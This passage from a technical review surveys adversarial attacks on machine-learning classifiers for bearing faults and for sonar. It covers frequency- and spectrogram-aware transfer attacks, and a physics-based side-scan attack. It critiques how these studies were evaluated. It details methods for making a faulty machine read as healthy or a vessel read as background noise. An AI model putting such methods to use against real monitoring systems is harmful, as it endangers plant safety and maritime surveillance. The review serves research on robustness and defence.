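Later attacks alter the waveform itself. On waveforms, FGSM and PGD transfer less well than their white-box results would suggest. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, looked for the reason in the signal's frequencies. A Fourier transform splits a window into evenly spaced frequencies called bins. Their CWRU windows had 2,048 samples at 48,000 samples per second, so the bins were 23.4 hertz apart. The healthy bearing's average spectrum had peaks near bins 180 and 360, or about 4.2 and 8.4 kilohertz.

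When the researchers used FGSM or PGD to turn an inner-race fault into "normal", the surrogate gave the wrong answer, but the altered signal had no peaks at those bins. Neither method requires them. The gradient leads to the nearest point where the surrogate's output changes, which can be far from any real recording of a healthy bearing. Another network's decision boundary may lie elsewhere in this region without real recordings, in which case that network would still diagnose the fault. An engineer who looked at the spectrum could also see that something was wrong.

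Their remedy, the frequency information-based transfer attack (FITA), adds a second aim. Before the attack, the program averages the spectra of all the windows in each class to get a typical spectrum, φ, for each. The attack then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the surrogate's loss J for the altered signal, as PGD does.
2. Compute the spectrum F of the altered signal, and compare it with the typical spectrum of the true state, φ_y, and of some other state, φ_c. The attacker can pick that other state or leave it to chance.
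3. Take a step that raises J + β × T, and project the perturbation back into the budget.

The term T is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three things:

T = max( ‖F − φ_y‖² − ‖F − φ_c‖² + ξ, 0 )

The margin ξ was 1 and the weight β was 100. Multiplying out the squares in T gives 2F · (φ_c − φ_y) plus a constant for the difference between the two distances. The attack therefore adds energy in the bins where the imitated state usually has more than the true state, and removes it where the imitated state usually has less. T does not depend on the surrogate's weights, only on the data, which is the main argument for expecting the attack to transfer.

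As written, though, the formula would normally give the frequency term no effect at the start. A clean signal normally lies much closer to its own class's spectrum than to another's, so the difference is well below zero, and both T and its slope are zero. Since the altered signals did acquire the peaks at bins 180 and 360, the program that produced the results presumably handled this differently.

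#### Results on two rigs

Lee and colleagues tested FITA on the CWRU data and on recordings from a rig at Dongguk University (DU) in Seoul. The DU rig has three bearings on one shaft, so vibration from the neighbouring bearings mixes with that of the bearing under test. It ran at 900 revolutions per minute, and its sensors took 10,000 samples per second. Both datasets had four classes. The researchers trained six networks on each dataset and used each network in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other five, giving 30 surrogate-target pairs. All the attacks had a budget of 0.1 on signals scaled from −1 to 1.

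The earlier attacks were FGSM, PGD and two transfer methods from image recognition, DIM and TIM. DIM randomly transforms the input at each step so that the perturbation does not depend too closely on one network, and TIM smooths the gradient for the same purpose. The table gives the targets' F1 score under attack, averaged over the 30 pairs. A lower score means a more successful attack.

| Dataset and aim | FGSM | PGD | DIM | TIM | FITA |
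|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, arbitrary wrong state | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CWRU, chosen state | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DU, arbitrary wrong state | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DU, chosen state | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Lee and colleagues report that FITA beat the earlier attacks by an average of about 13 percentage points of F1 score on CWRU and 19 on DU. The advantage depended on the attacker's aim. When the attacker wanted the classifier to output a chosen state, FITA beat the best of the other attacks by 13 points on CWRU and 15 on DU. When any wrong state would do, it led by 4 points on CWRU and had no lead on DU.

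The result for attacks that aim for a chosen state matters more for safety. With WDCNN, the network with wide filters, as the surrogate, FITA's success rate exceeded the other attacks' most clearly when it disguised one of the three faults as normal. Chen and Yan had found this error the hardest to produce, even with full access to the model.

WDCNN was also the hardest network to attack on CWRU. Against chosen-state attacks generated on the other five networks, it kept an F1 score of 0.97 or 0.98, even when the attack was FITA.

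The choice of surrogate often mattered more than the choice of attack. Two of the six networks, LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN, have nearly the same design. Untargeted PGD examples computed on either one reduced the other's F1 score to about 0.1 on CWRU and to zero on DU, which is as good as a white-box attack and better than FITA. With a plain multilayer perceptron as the surrogate, the same attack on DU left every target's F1 score at 0.96 or above. FITA helps most when the attacker guesses the target's network type badly.

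*Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, a power-grid study by Cheng, Yu and Follum, shows the same pattern. They trained five image-type networks to recognise disturbances in two years of real measurements from the western United States, then tried 60 combinations of surrogate, target and attack method. In 55 of them, fewer than 40 per cent of the perturbations transferred to the target. Four of the five exceptions paired ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, two versions of the same design.

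A perturbation budget of 0.1 is large, although both bearing studies describe their perturbations as hard to see in the waveform. In a noise-like window of 2,048 samples, the highest peak is usually three to four times the standard deviation, so after scaling to ±1 the standard deviation is about 0.3. A perturbation that used the whole budget at every sample would have about a third of the vibration's typical amplitude, giving an SNR of about 9.5 decibels. The SNR would be lower still for a window with sharp knocks, because its peaks are higher relative to the rest of the signal.

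### Do the "normal" peaks belong to the bearing?

An attack that imitates the healthy spectrum copies a tone at 4.2 kilohertz that the bearing's geometry does not explain. The CWRU bearing's knock rates lie between about 100 and 165 per second, and a healthy bearing does not knock. A second peak at about twice the tone's frequency suggests a single repeating source, perhaps the motor or its electrical supply, although bins 23 hertz wide are too coarse to be sure.

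The same motor was running during the faulty-bearing recordings, so a tone from it should be in them too. It could easily be hard to see there, because each window is scaled by its own largest values and strong knocks would shrink everything else. On this reading, the peaks are the rig's background hum, which stands out only when there is nothing louder.

The sampling rate can be ruled out as a possible source of error. The CWRU files mix two rates, but *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) used file lengths to confirm that the normal recordings have 48,000 samples per second, so the conversion to 4.2 and 8.4 kilohertz is right. Assuming 12,000 samples per second would place the same peaks near 1.05 and 2.1 kilohertz.

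The dataset is not enough to determine where the peaks come from. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that it contains a single healthy bearing configuration, and Case School of Engineering lists only four normal recordings, one for each motor load. All the "normal" windows therefore share the same bearing, mounting and motor.

Comparing the fastest and slowest shaft speeds would partly test where the signal comes from. A signal tied to the shaft would shift by about seven frequency bins between them, while a resonance or a fixed electrical tone would not. Lee and colleagues merged the four loads and did not report this comparison. A better test would put a second healthy bearing in the same rig, and the first one in a different rig.

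If the peaks belong to the rig, FITA would still fool a network trained on the same recordings, because that network learned to associate the rig's hum with normal operation. FITA's success would then be weaker evidence that it works on other machines, where a model trained on many rigs might not rely on such a cue. The DU results do not settle this, because the researchers analysed the imitated frequencies only for CWRU. The DU rig records 10,000 samples per second and so captures nothing above 5 kilohertz, which rules out a peak at 8.4 kilohertz in its recordings but not one at 4.2.

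### Changing the spectrogram

A spectrum of the whole window shows which frequencies are present but not when. The spectrogram-aware ensemble method (SAEM) of Kim and colleagues, a group that overlaps with FITA's, works on the spectrogram instead. Its extra term pushes the altered signal's spectrogram, S(x + δ), away from the original and towards that of a real recording x* from another class:

1 − cos( S(x + δ), S(x) ) + cos( S(x + δ), S(x*) )

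Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two spectrograms have the same pattern, whatever their overall strength.

A spectrogram divides a signal into short windows, and SAEM uses two window lengths at once, 128 and 1,024 samples. At 48,000 samples per second, a 128-sample window lasts 2.7 milliseconds, short enough to separate outer-race knocks that come 9 or 10 milliseconds apart, but its frequency bands are 375 hertz wide. A 1,024-sample window has bands of 47 hertz but blurs neighbouring knocks together.

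Combining stretches of different lengths helped less than the method's name suggests. With WDCNN as the surrogate, the targets' accuracy fell by an average of 41 percentage points with stretches of 128 samples alone, 42 with 512 alone and 43 with 128 and 1,024 together. It fell by only 24 points with stretches of four samples, which hold almost no frequency information. Most of the gain over PGD thus came from including any reasonable spectrogram in the objective.

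Across 20 pairs of networks on CWRU, SAEM lowered accuracy by 41 points on average, compared with 29 for the next-best attack, NIA, which comes from speech recognition. FGSM lowered it by 24 points and PGD by 22. PGD's extra steps are useful in white-box attacks but brought no benefit here, and in some pairs PGD became less successful as the number of steps rose. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because each further step fits the perturbation more closely to the peculiarities of the surrogate.

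The CWRU comparison between PGD and TIFGSM, a smoothing attack from image recognition, is doubtful because their results agree to the last printed digit in all 20 pairs. Two different attacks are unlikely to match this closely, so either a setting made them identical or someone copied a column.

The lead was smaller on the group's own rig, at 38 points against 33 for NIA and 32 for PGD. The rig's description matches the DU rig in the FITA study, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence on two datasets. Neither paper compares FITA with SAEM.

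### From waveforms to spectrograms

All the bearing networks in the FITA and SAEM studies take the raw waveform as input, while many sound classifiers, including most ship classifiers, take a spectrogram. Tian, Long and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (IJCAI 2025) that perturbations transfer poorly between the two kinds of model. They used one-second clips of street noise from the UrbanSound8k dataset and a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

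A perturbation computed on a waveform network succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases against waveform input but only 19.0 per cent against mel-spectrogram input. A perturbation computed on a mel-spectrogram network succeeded in 88.6 per cent of cases against mel-spectrogram input and 23.7 per cent against waveform input.

The high figures appear to be success rates on the surrogates themselves, which makes them white-box results. They therefore exaggerate the contrast with 19 per cent. The fair comparison is with the team's main experiment, in which even a perturbation computed on one network of each type succeeded against only 35 to 62 per cent of clips on other ordinary waveform networks.

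Two things hinder the transfer of attacks between waveform and spectrogram networks. Converting a waveform to a mel-spectrogram is a nonlinear step that discards phase and merges frequencies, so the finely aligned changes that add up in a waveform network may cancel out. In the other direction, a change to a spectrogram has no exact counterpart in the waveform, and the attacker can only transmit a waveform. However, the conversion is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of a spectrogram network's loss with respect to each waveform sample.

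Tian and colleagues attack waveform and spectrogram networks at once by raising the loss on a weighted sum of the outputs of one network of each type. With equal weights the waveform network dominated, and success against the spectrogram surrogate was only 73.8 per cent. Their Adaptive Inter-domain Ensemble (AIE) therefore resets the weights at every step. It takes a trial step against each network separately and one against the sum, then measures how closely each network's output matches that of the sum. If the waveform network matches better, its weight falls. For instance, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.35 when the spectrogram network's match is only 0.8 times as good.

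The adaptive weights mainly restored the attack's strength against the spectrogram surrogate, raising success from 73.8 to 89.8 per cent. Average success rose only from 35 to 39 per cent against five spectrogram networks that the attack had not used, one of them hardened by adversarial training, and from 36.0 to 36.5 per cent against five unseen waveform networks. The team repeated the test on ship recordings from ShipsEar, and the adaptive version again did better in their charts.

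### What the attacker already has

All three bearing studies trained the surrogate and the target on data from the same machine, so none tested whether an attack built on one rig works against a model trained on another. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained the two models on different windows from the same bearings. Kim and colleagues let the attacker use a public dataset, but they trained the targets on that dataset too.

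This omission probably makes the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. According to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), dividing the CWRU data by operating condition leaves the same physical bearings in the training and test sets, and networks trained on such data produce similar internal features for signals from the same bearing. If two networks have both learned to recognise particular bearings, a perturbation that exploits this shortcut in one will tend to work on the other. A plant's own model, trained on its own machines, would have different shortcuts.

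The attacker also knows how the target prepares its input. In the FITA and SAEM experiments, the surrogate and the target use windows of the same length, scaled in the same way, and each perturbation starts exactly where the window does. If a server cut its windows a few hundred samples later, it would receive the end of one perturbation and the start of the next. A wrong guess about window length could be worse. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* notes that 1,024 samples cover about 2.5 turns of the shaft in CWRU data at 12,000 samples per second, but at most a third of a turn in another public dataset. Lee and colleagues place signal preparation on the device near the machine, where an intruder could observe it, whereas an intruder would have to guess the settings if the server prepared the signal.

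Querying the target could make up for some of these gaps. Cheng and colleagues combined a surrogate's gradient with a gradient estimated from up to 1,000 queries to the target. Their success rates on the four power-grid targets were 36 to 65 per cent, compared with 29 to 58 per cent for the best query-only method. The average number of queries per signal ranged from about 400 to 680. In a factory, the monitoring system would receive each query as a new set of readings from the machine.

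## Attacks on passive sonar and side-scan sonar classifiers

Most of the evidence on passive sonar comes from one white-box study, *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, in which Feng, Zhu and colleagues attacked four ship classifiers. They tried only untargeted attacks, which altered the mel-spectrogram rather than the recorded sound.

The team took 1,440 five-second segments from ShipsEar and 10,000 from DeepShip, trained the networks on 70 per cent of each set and tested them on the rest. ResNet18 and DenseNet169 are convolutional designs from image recognition. The Spectrogram Transformer Model (STM) cuts the spectrogram into square patches and compares every patch with every other. The UATR-Transformer, which Feng and Zhu introduced in 2022, builds up its patches in stages, which helps it capture local detail. On unaltered segments,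 the UATR-Transformer was the most accurate of the four and STM the least, though all four exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on ShipsEar.

### Four ship classifiers under FGSM and PGD

The table gives accuracy on the ShipsEar test segments, with the published SNR in brackets. The team does not state how many steps PGD took.

| Attack and budget ε | ResNet18 | DenseNet169 | STM | UATR-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
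| FGSM, 0.01 | 84.5% (22.6 dB) | 67.9% (23.4 dB) | 31.6% (24.3 dB) | 15.9% (21.9 dB) |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 62.4% (20.5 dB) | 36.3% (17.9 dB) | 24.9% (21.2 dB) | 0.5% (18.8 dB) |
| FGSM, 0.04 | 24.7% (16.9 dB) | 12.7% (16.6 dB) | 22.4% (18.0 dB) | 0% (16.3 dB) |
| FGSM, 0.06 | 13.2% (15.0 dB) | 5.5% (15.0 dB) | 20.1% (15.9 dB) | 0% (14.9 dB) |
| PGD, 0.01 | 83.8% (23.9 dB) | 53.1% (21.8 dB) | 23.3% (24.1 dB) | 8.1% (22.6 dB) |
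| PGD, 0.02 | 53.6% (21.0 dB) | 12.0% (21.2 dB) | 21.2% (22.3 dB) | 0% (20.4 dB) |
| PGD, 0.04 | 12.2% (18.9 dB) | 3.5% (18.3 dB) | 19.9% (20.2 dB) | 0% (18.3 dB) |
| PGD, 0.06 | 6.9% (16.3 dB) | 2.8% (16.9 dB) | 18.7% (19.4 dB) | 0% (17.1 dB) |

The UATR-Transformer was the most accurate network on clean data but the easiest to fool. At ε = 0.02, PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, while ResNet18 still classified 53.6 per cent of the segments correctly. On DeepShip, PGD reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, DenseNet169 and the UATR-Transformer to nearly zero at the largest perturbation budgets.

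PGD's advantage over FGSM is easier to interpret here than in Chen and Yan's bearing experiment, where PGD's perturbation had nearly ten times the energy of FGSM's. Feng and colleagues kept both attacks within the same perturbation budget, and PGD's perturbation was fainter in 21 of the 24 comparisons they tabulated. PGD's greater success must therefore come from recomputing the gradient.

STM's accuracy falls steeply at the smallest budget and then stays near 20 per cent as the budget grows. Under PGD it even rises slightly, from 17.8 per cent at ε = 0.05 to 18.7 per cent at 0.06. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one permits, so a fully effective attack cannot do worse with a larger budget. Feng and colleagues credit the plain Transformer design with learning higher-level representations that resist large perturbations. It is at least as likely that the attacks failed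 to find effective perturbations. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of the loss can round to zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow. If this happened to the segments of one class out of five, accuracy would level off at about 20 per cent. An attack with a different loss function, or one computed on another network, would show whether STM is robust.

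Under attack, the networks tended to confuse similar types of ship. On ShipsEar, all four had trouble separating small craft (motorboats, pilot boats and sailing boats) from passenger vessels. On DeepShip, they labelled many tankers as cargo ships, which they also tended to do without an attack. As with the bearings, the attacker mostly exploits class boundaries that were already weak.

Some errors were more serious. ShipsEar has a class for background noise, and labelling a real vessel as background is the sonar counterpart of hiding a machine fault. In the team's printed examples for ε = 0.06, both attacks made ResNet18 mislabel two vessels as background noise, one from the fishing-boat and tug class and one from the class of liners and vehicle ferries. The attacks were untargeted, so these examples show that the error can occur but not how often an attacker could produce it deliberately.

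### Doubts about the published noise levels

Feng and colleagues describe perturbations with an SNR of 14 to 25 decibels as imperceptible to human hearing. They base this on a visual comparison of spectrograms, which look nearly alike up to about ε = 0.06. They did not run a listening test, and an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound.

The reported signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) are doubtful. The team standardised the inputs of the two convolutional networks, so FGSM with a budget of 0.01 should give an SNR of 40 decibels, but the table lists about 23. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the perturbation's amplitude by six, which should lower the SNR by 15.6 decibels, but the published values fall by only 7.0 to 8.4.

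Code that took ten times the logarithm of the amplitude ratio without first squaring the ratio would produce this halving. For the convolutional networks, this error would give 20 decibels at ε = 0.01 and 12 at ε = 0.06, within about 3 decibels of the published values. The fit is poorer for the Transformers, so there may be another error too. If the squaring was omitted, the perturbations were fainter than the paper reports, and the networks were more fragile.

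The budget is a more reliable measure of the perturbation's size. Ship classifiers usually work with the logarithm of the energy in each cell of the spectrogram. If these values have a standard deviation of 10 decibels across the dataset, a budget of 0.06 standard deviations lets the attacker raise or lower each cell by up to 0.6 decibels, or about 15 per cent in energy. The attacker can choose the direction of change separately for each of the spectrogram's 65,536 cells.

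### What a change of scale does to the budget

Feng and colleagues also tested whether input preparation affects robustness. On ShipsEar, networks generally resisted attack better when their inputs had a standard deviation of 1 rather than 0.5, and Feng and colleagues recommend the larger value.

Much of this gain may come from the units. Let x be a spectrogram with a standard deviation of 1, and let z = x/2 be the same spectrogram scaled to 0.5. Take any classifier f that works on x. Doubling the weights in its first layer gives a classifier g that works on z, with

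g(z) = f(2z) = f(x)

The two give the same answers on clean data. If an attacker now adds a perturbation δ to z, the result is

g(z + δ) = f(2z + 2δ) = f(x + 2δ)

An attack on g with a budget of ε is therefore the same as an attack on f with a budget of 2ε. The attacker can use a perturbation twice as large relative to the signal, a difference of 6 decibels, but the network itself is no weaker.

With an input standard deviation of 1, ResNet18's accuracy under FGSM was 62.4 per cent at ε = 0.02 and 24.7 per cent at ε = 0.04. By this argument, rescaling the input to a standard deviation of 0.5 while keeping ε at 0.02 should reduce accuracy to about 24.7 per cent, a loss of nearly 38 points due only to the change of scale. Feng and colleagues do report a sharp drop for ResNet18 at 0.5. They suggest that the smaller value amplifies high-frequency perturbations, but rescaling multiplies every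 part of the spectrogram by the same number, so it affects all frequencies equally.

A fair test would compare a network at a standard deviation of 0.5 and budget ε with the same network at a standard deviation of 1 and budget 2ε, but the published comparison uses equal budgets. Some real difference could remain, because training may not find equivalent networks at the two scales. Scaling alone also cannot explain why, with MFCC features (explained below), STM was more robust at a standard deviation of 1 for budgets under 0.025 but at 0.5 for larger budgets. The attack on STM may have stalled, as its flat accuracy curves suggest, and this may have caused the reversal.

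The same problem affects the main table, because the team scaled the Transformers' inputs to 0.5 and the convolutional networks' inputs to 1. Feng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks cope better with small perturbations, but a fair comparison requires doubling the convolutional networks' budget. PGD at ε = 0.01 left STM with 23.3 per cent and the UATR-Transformer with 8.1 per cent. At ε = 0.02, DenseNet169 had 12.0 per cent, which is between the two Transformers, and ResNet18 had 53.6 per cent. At the next matching pair of budgets, 0.02 for the Transformers and 0.04 for the convolutional networks, STM led with 21.2 per cent and ResNet18 had 12.2 per cent. The experiment therefore does not support a general ranking of the two kinds of network.

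### MFCC features

The second finding on input preparation concerns mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC). For each time step, the program takes the logarithms of the mel-band energies and calculates how strongly they follow each of a series of cosine curves, from slowly to rapidly varying. Each result is one coefficient. The first few coefficients capture the broad shape of the spectrum, and later ones capture the fine detail.

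On clean ShipsEar segments, the networks were slightly less accurate with MFCC inputs than with mel-spectrograms. With MFCC, three reached about 92 per cent and STM nearly 90 per cent. Under attack, the networks were more accurate with MFCC inputs, particularly at budgets below 0.04, but at 0.06 both convolutional networks still fell below 20 per cent and both Transformers below 30 per cent.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the cosine transform, which compresses the information into fewer numbers and, they argue, thereby dampens the perturbation. That would make sense if the attacker altered the mel-spectrogram or the waveform before the transform. However, their method adds the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. If they did the same with MFCC, the perturbation never passed through the transform.

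Another possible explanation is scale. Because the transform concentrates energy, a few coefficients vary a great deal and most vary little. If eight of 128 coefficients carried all the variation and the overall standard deviation was 1, each of the eight would have a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 128/8). A budget of 0.06 could then change each of them by only 1.5 per cent of its standard deviation, compared with 6 per cent for a mel-spectrogram cell with a standard deviation of 1. Liftering, a later step that boosts some of the weaker coefficients, would reduce this difference. Attacking the waveform for both kinds of classifier would avoid the problem, because the budget would be in the same units for both.

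### What the heat maps showed

The team applied Grad-CAM to see which parts of a spectrogram the networks used. This method weights each feature map in a late layer of the network by how strongly it affects the score of a chosen class, then adds the weighted maps together. Regions that raise the score appear bright when the result is laid over the input.

On clean segments, the convolutional networks focused on small regions, while the Transformers drew on several frequency ranges at once. In the ShipsEar examples, ResNet18 focused mainly on the frequency features of the four vessel classes and DenseNet169 mainly on background noise. After an attack, the bright regions of the heat maps moved, and the team concludes that perturbations make the networks focus on unexpected features. However, STM's heat maps hardly changed on DeepShip, especially under FGSM.

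The shift in the regions that Grad-CAM highlights is weaker evidence than it appears. Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, and the attack changes which class the network predicts. If each map explains the predicted class, the maps before and after the attack explain different classes and would differ anyway. Computing both maps for the same class would show whether the evidence for "tanker" had vanished or whether stronger evidence for "cargo" had appeared alongside it.

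### Networks that recognise the recording

DenseNet169's focus on background noise points to a weakness in the experiment. Feng and colleagues cut the recordings into segments before assigning 70 per cent of the segments to training, so segments from the same recording can end up in both the training data and the held-out data. A network can then score well by recognising a particular ship, or the noise around it on the day of the recording.

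Sharing ships between training and test data can greatly inflate accuracy. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the splits of existing datasets so that no ship appeared in both. On DeepShip, an image Transformer with mel-spectrogram input scored 71.0 per cent when ships were shared and 58.8 per cent when they were not. DeepShip's tug class contains only 17 vessels, so a model could easily memorise them. On VTUAD, a dataset of one-second segments, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 41.6 per cent. The VTUAD test shuffled short segments, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' procedure than the shuffling of whole recordings in the DeepShip test.

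ShipsEar has the same problem. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) reached 99.1 per cent with a network of only two convolutional layers on a commonly used set of five-second segments, but could not establish which recordings the segments came from. They cite another study that did not split any ShipsEar recording between training and test data, and obtained 63.96 per cent with ResNet18, one of the four networks that Feng and colleagues attacked. Differences in data preparation may explain part of the gap.

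A classifier that gets 64 per cent of unfamiliar ships right cannot lose the roughly 70 percentage points reported under the stronger PGD attacks. It is unknown whether such a classifier would also be easier to attack. Cues tied to one recording, such as a faint hum, may be easy to overwrite, so a classifier that doesn't rely on them could be harder to attack. But test segments that closely resemble training segments may lie far from any decision boundary, and a fair split would remove that protection. Repeating the attack on a split by vessel would answer the question, and the lists that Hashemi and colleagues published make this straightforward.

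### Later attacks on ship sounds

Few attacks on passive sonar classifiers have appeared since 2023. The closest is the Adaptive Inter-domain Ensemble, an audio attack by Tian and colleagues, who used ship recordings only as a secondary test.

*Cross-representation transferable adversarial examples generation for audio classification*, published in a Chinese network-security journal in 2025, similarly reports that adversarial examples computed on a raw-waveform surrogate failed against models that use mel-spectrograms. The paper covers audio in general rather than sonar, and nobody appears to have published a full study of such transfer for ship classifiers. Researchers have published targeted attacks on bearing fault classifiers, but none that try to make a submarine or a trawler pass for a particular kind of merchant ship.

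### The Lambertian attack on side-scan images

FGSM and PGD run on side-scan images without modification, but they treat each pixel as an independent number, so they can brighten an acoustic shadow from which no sound could return. One attack instead uses a model of how side-scan images form.

A rough patch of seabed scatters sound in all directions. It intercepts the most sound when it faces the sonar squarely, and less when it is tilted. The angle of incidence, θ, lies between the arriving sound and a line perpendicular to the patch, and the intercepted sound is proportional to cos θ. In a common form of this Lambertian model, the brightness of a pixel is

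I = Φ × R × cos θ

where Φ is the strength of the sound that reaches the patch and R is the reflectivity of its surface. Some versions square the cosine, because a tilted patch also sends less sound back towards the sonar.

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (Ma, Jiang and Yu, 2023) presents the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA), which is based on the Lambertian model. LASA splits a sonar image into three parameters, changes them to raise the classifier's loss, and recombines them into an altered image. It has a single-step version, like FGSM, and a multi-step version, like PGD.

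The chain rule of calculus connects the parameters to the loss. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel's brightness, then in the form of the model given above the other slopes are

slope for R = g × Φ × cos θ

slope for θ = −g × Φ × R × sin θ

Both derivatives contain Φ, so they are zero where no sound reaches the seabed, and the shadow stays dark. The effect of tilting a patch depends on the angle of incidence. At 60 degrees, turning the patch 2 degrees towards the sonar brightens its pixel by 6 per cent, but at 10 degrees the same turn brightens it by only 0.6 per cent. Side-scan sonar points out to both sides and images most of the seabed at large angles, where small changes of slope affect brightness most.

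Ma, Jiang and Yu tested the attack on side-scan images in three categories, where random guessing would be right about a third of the time. One step of the attack reduced the accuracy of a well-trained ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet18, to 7.31 per cent, and many steps reduced it to zero. Targeted attacks succeeded in 97.03 per cent of cases, far more often than in Chen and Yan's bearing experiment, where targeted PGD reached at most 31 per cent on five of the six networks. Having only three categories may explain part of the difference, because there are fewer decision boundaries between an input and its target.

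The team says these results far exceed those of existing attacks, which were designed for optical images. A large lead over an attack such as PGD would be surprising at equal perturbation size, since PGD alone drove the accuracy of the UATR-Transformer to zero and that of two other ship classifiers close to it. The comparison depends on how much change each attack could make. The new attack limits changes to reflectivity and slope, which multiply each other, so modest changes in both can alter a bright pixel by more than a fixed limit on brightness would allow. A comparison at equal SNR would separate the benefit of the physical model from the benefit of a larger perturbation.

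LASA is still a digital attack, because the program edits a stored image, but the physical model makes its altered images more plausible. An image that corresponds to some seabed, with some surface and slope, is harder to dismiss as an artefact than one with light in its shadows. The team also reports that training on LASA examples made the classifier more robust.

### ROSAR and the harbour wall

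*ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) uses attacks to find a detector's weak points and retrain it. The team was concerned with the sonar's ordinary noise rather than an attacker. They used a small version of YOLOX, an object detector, which locates and labels things in an image. It was light enough to run on board an underwater vehicle and had learned from a larger model to find harbour walls in side-scan images. For every candidate box, the detector outputs an objectness score, which measures its confidence that the box contains something, and a score for each class.

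Three new sets of images were recorded at the port of Leixões in Portugal. The clean set came from an ordinary mission. For the surface set, the vehicle travelled at the surface in windy weather. For the noisy set, the vehicle went out in a storm, and its transducer kept leaving the water, which caused black lines across the images.

#### Stating and testing a safety property

Aubard and colleagues wrote two safety properties for the detector. Each property has a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and the detector satisfies it if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

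- **P1, noise everywhere.** Every pixel may change by up to a fraction ε of its own value. The box must keep an objectness score above the threshold, and the correct class must keep the highest score.
- **P2, dark lines.** The pixels in a randomly chosen set of rows may darken to as little as ε times their original value, while all other rows stay the same. The condition on the output is as in P1.

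In both, ε is a proportion of each pixel's value rather than a fixed amount as in FGSM, so black pixels stay black. P2 also reverses the scale, so that lower values of ε permit more darkening. A value of 0.95 permits at most 5 per cent.

Proving such a property for a network of this size is infeasible with present methods, so the team searched for violations instead. For each detected box, they ran PGD within the property's limits for up to two minutes. If PGD found an altered image that broke the output condition, the property was false at that ε. Otherwise, they treated the property as satisfied, while acknowledging that this is no guarantee.

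They then used a binary search of up to five steps to find the value of ε at which each box begins to fail. The search range was 0 to 0.08 for P1 and 0.60 to 1 for P2, so five steps locate the threshold to within 0.0025 and 0.0125, respectively. They used the altered images that PGD found during the search as training data, 1,017 for P1 and 1,462 for P2.

A third training set came from a patch attack, which covers one area of the image with a computed pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. The patch software did not work with YOLOX, so the team computed the patches on a surrogate detector, YOLOv5, and pasted them over the labelled objects in 151 images.

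#### What retraining gained

The paper's headline result is an improvement in robustness of up to 1.85 per cent. This figure matches the change in the median threshold for P2, which fell from 0.9544 to 0.9359 after retraining on P2 violations. The original detector typically tolerated computed darkening of up to 4.6 per cent in the chosen rows, and the retrained one up to 6.4 per cent, a gain of 1.85 percentage points, or about 40 per cent more darkening. For P1, the median tolerance nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37 per cent of each pixel's value.

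Both tolerances remain very small, and they have little to do with the storm, in which whole lines went completely black. The original detector still found 74 per cent of the labelled objects in the noisy set, yet PGD could defeat it with dark lines only a few per cent dimmer than normal. PGD is so effective because it can darken each pixel by a different amount, whereas real dropouts darken a row evenly.

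Retraining also changed how the detector behaved on ordinary images. Each cell in the table gives the share of objects found, the number of false alarms and the average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. All the retrained versions had 15 more rounds of training.

| Image set | Original | Retrained on P1 | Retrained on P2 | Retrained on patches |
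|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82%, 76, 0.64 | 54%, 15, 0.68 | 53%, 24, 0.64 | 39%, 4, 0.66 |
| Surface | 59%, 28, 0.60 | 37%, 0, 0.68 | 36%, 0, 0.67 | 30%, 0, 0.65 |
| Noisy | 74%, 143, 0.69 | 53%, 32, 0.71 | 56%, 46, 0.70 | 42%, 18, 0.67 |

The retrained detectors raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more objects. On the clean images, the detector retrained on P1 found 54 per cent of the objects, down from 82 per cent before retraining. Aubard and colleagues interpret the drop in false alarms as reduced overfitting and regard the retrained detectors as more reliable. Some of the change seems to come from the detectors reporting fewer objects overall, which an operator could also achieve by raising the original detector's confidence threshold. Average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, rose in most cases, by at most 0.08. A vehicle that uses the detector to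 avoid walls may be worse off with a retrained version unless someone lowers its threshold.

Training on patches helped robustness least. Under P1, the patch-trained detector had a higher median tolerance than the original but a lower mean (0.98 per cent against 1.07 per cent), and the same was true under P2. The team interprets this as more consistent behaviour across boxes.

The robustness test was also lenient. The detector retrained on P1 was tested only against P1 attacks, and the one retrained on P2 only against P2 attacks, all generated with the same PGD tool as the training images. Each attack targeted only the most confident box, so a detector might pass because the other boxes were not attacked.

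## Whether a perturbation can reach the sensor

The sonar attacks described so far, such as the one by Feng and colleagues on ship classifiers, alter digital data. An attacker with an underwater loudspeaker needs a sound that produces the altered spectrogram and reaches the hydrophone intact.

### Spectrograms that match no sound

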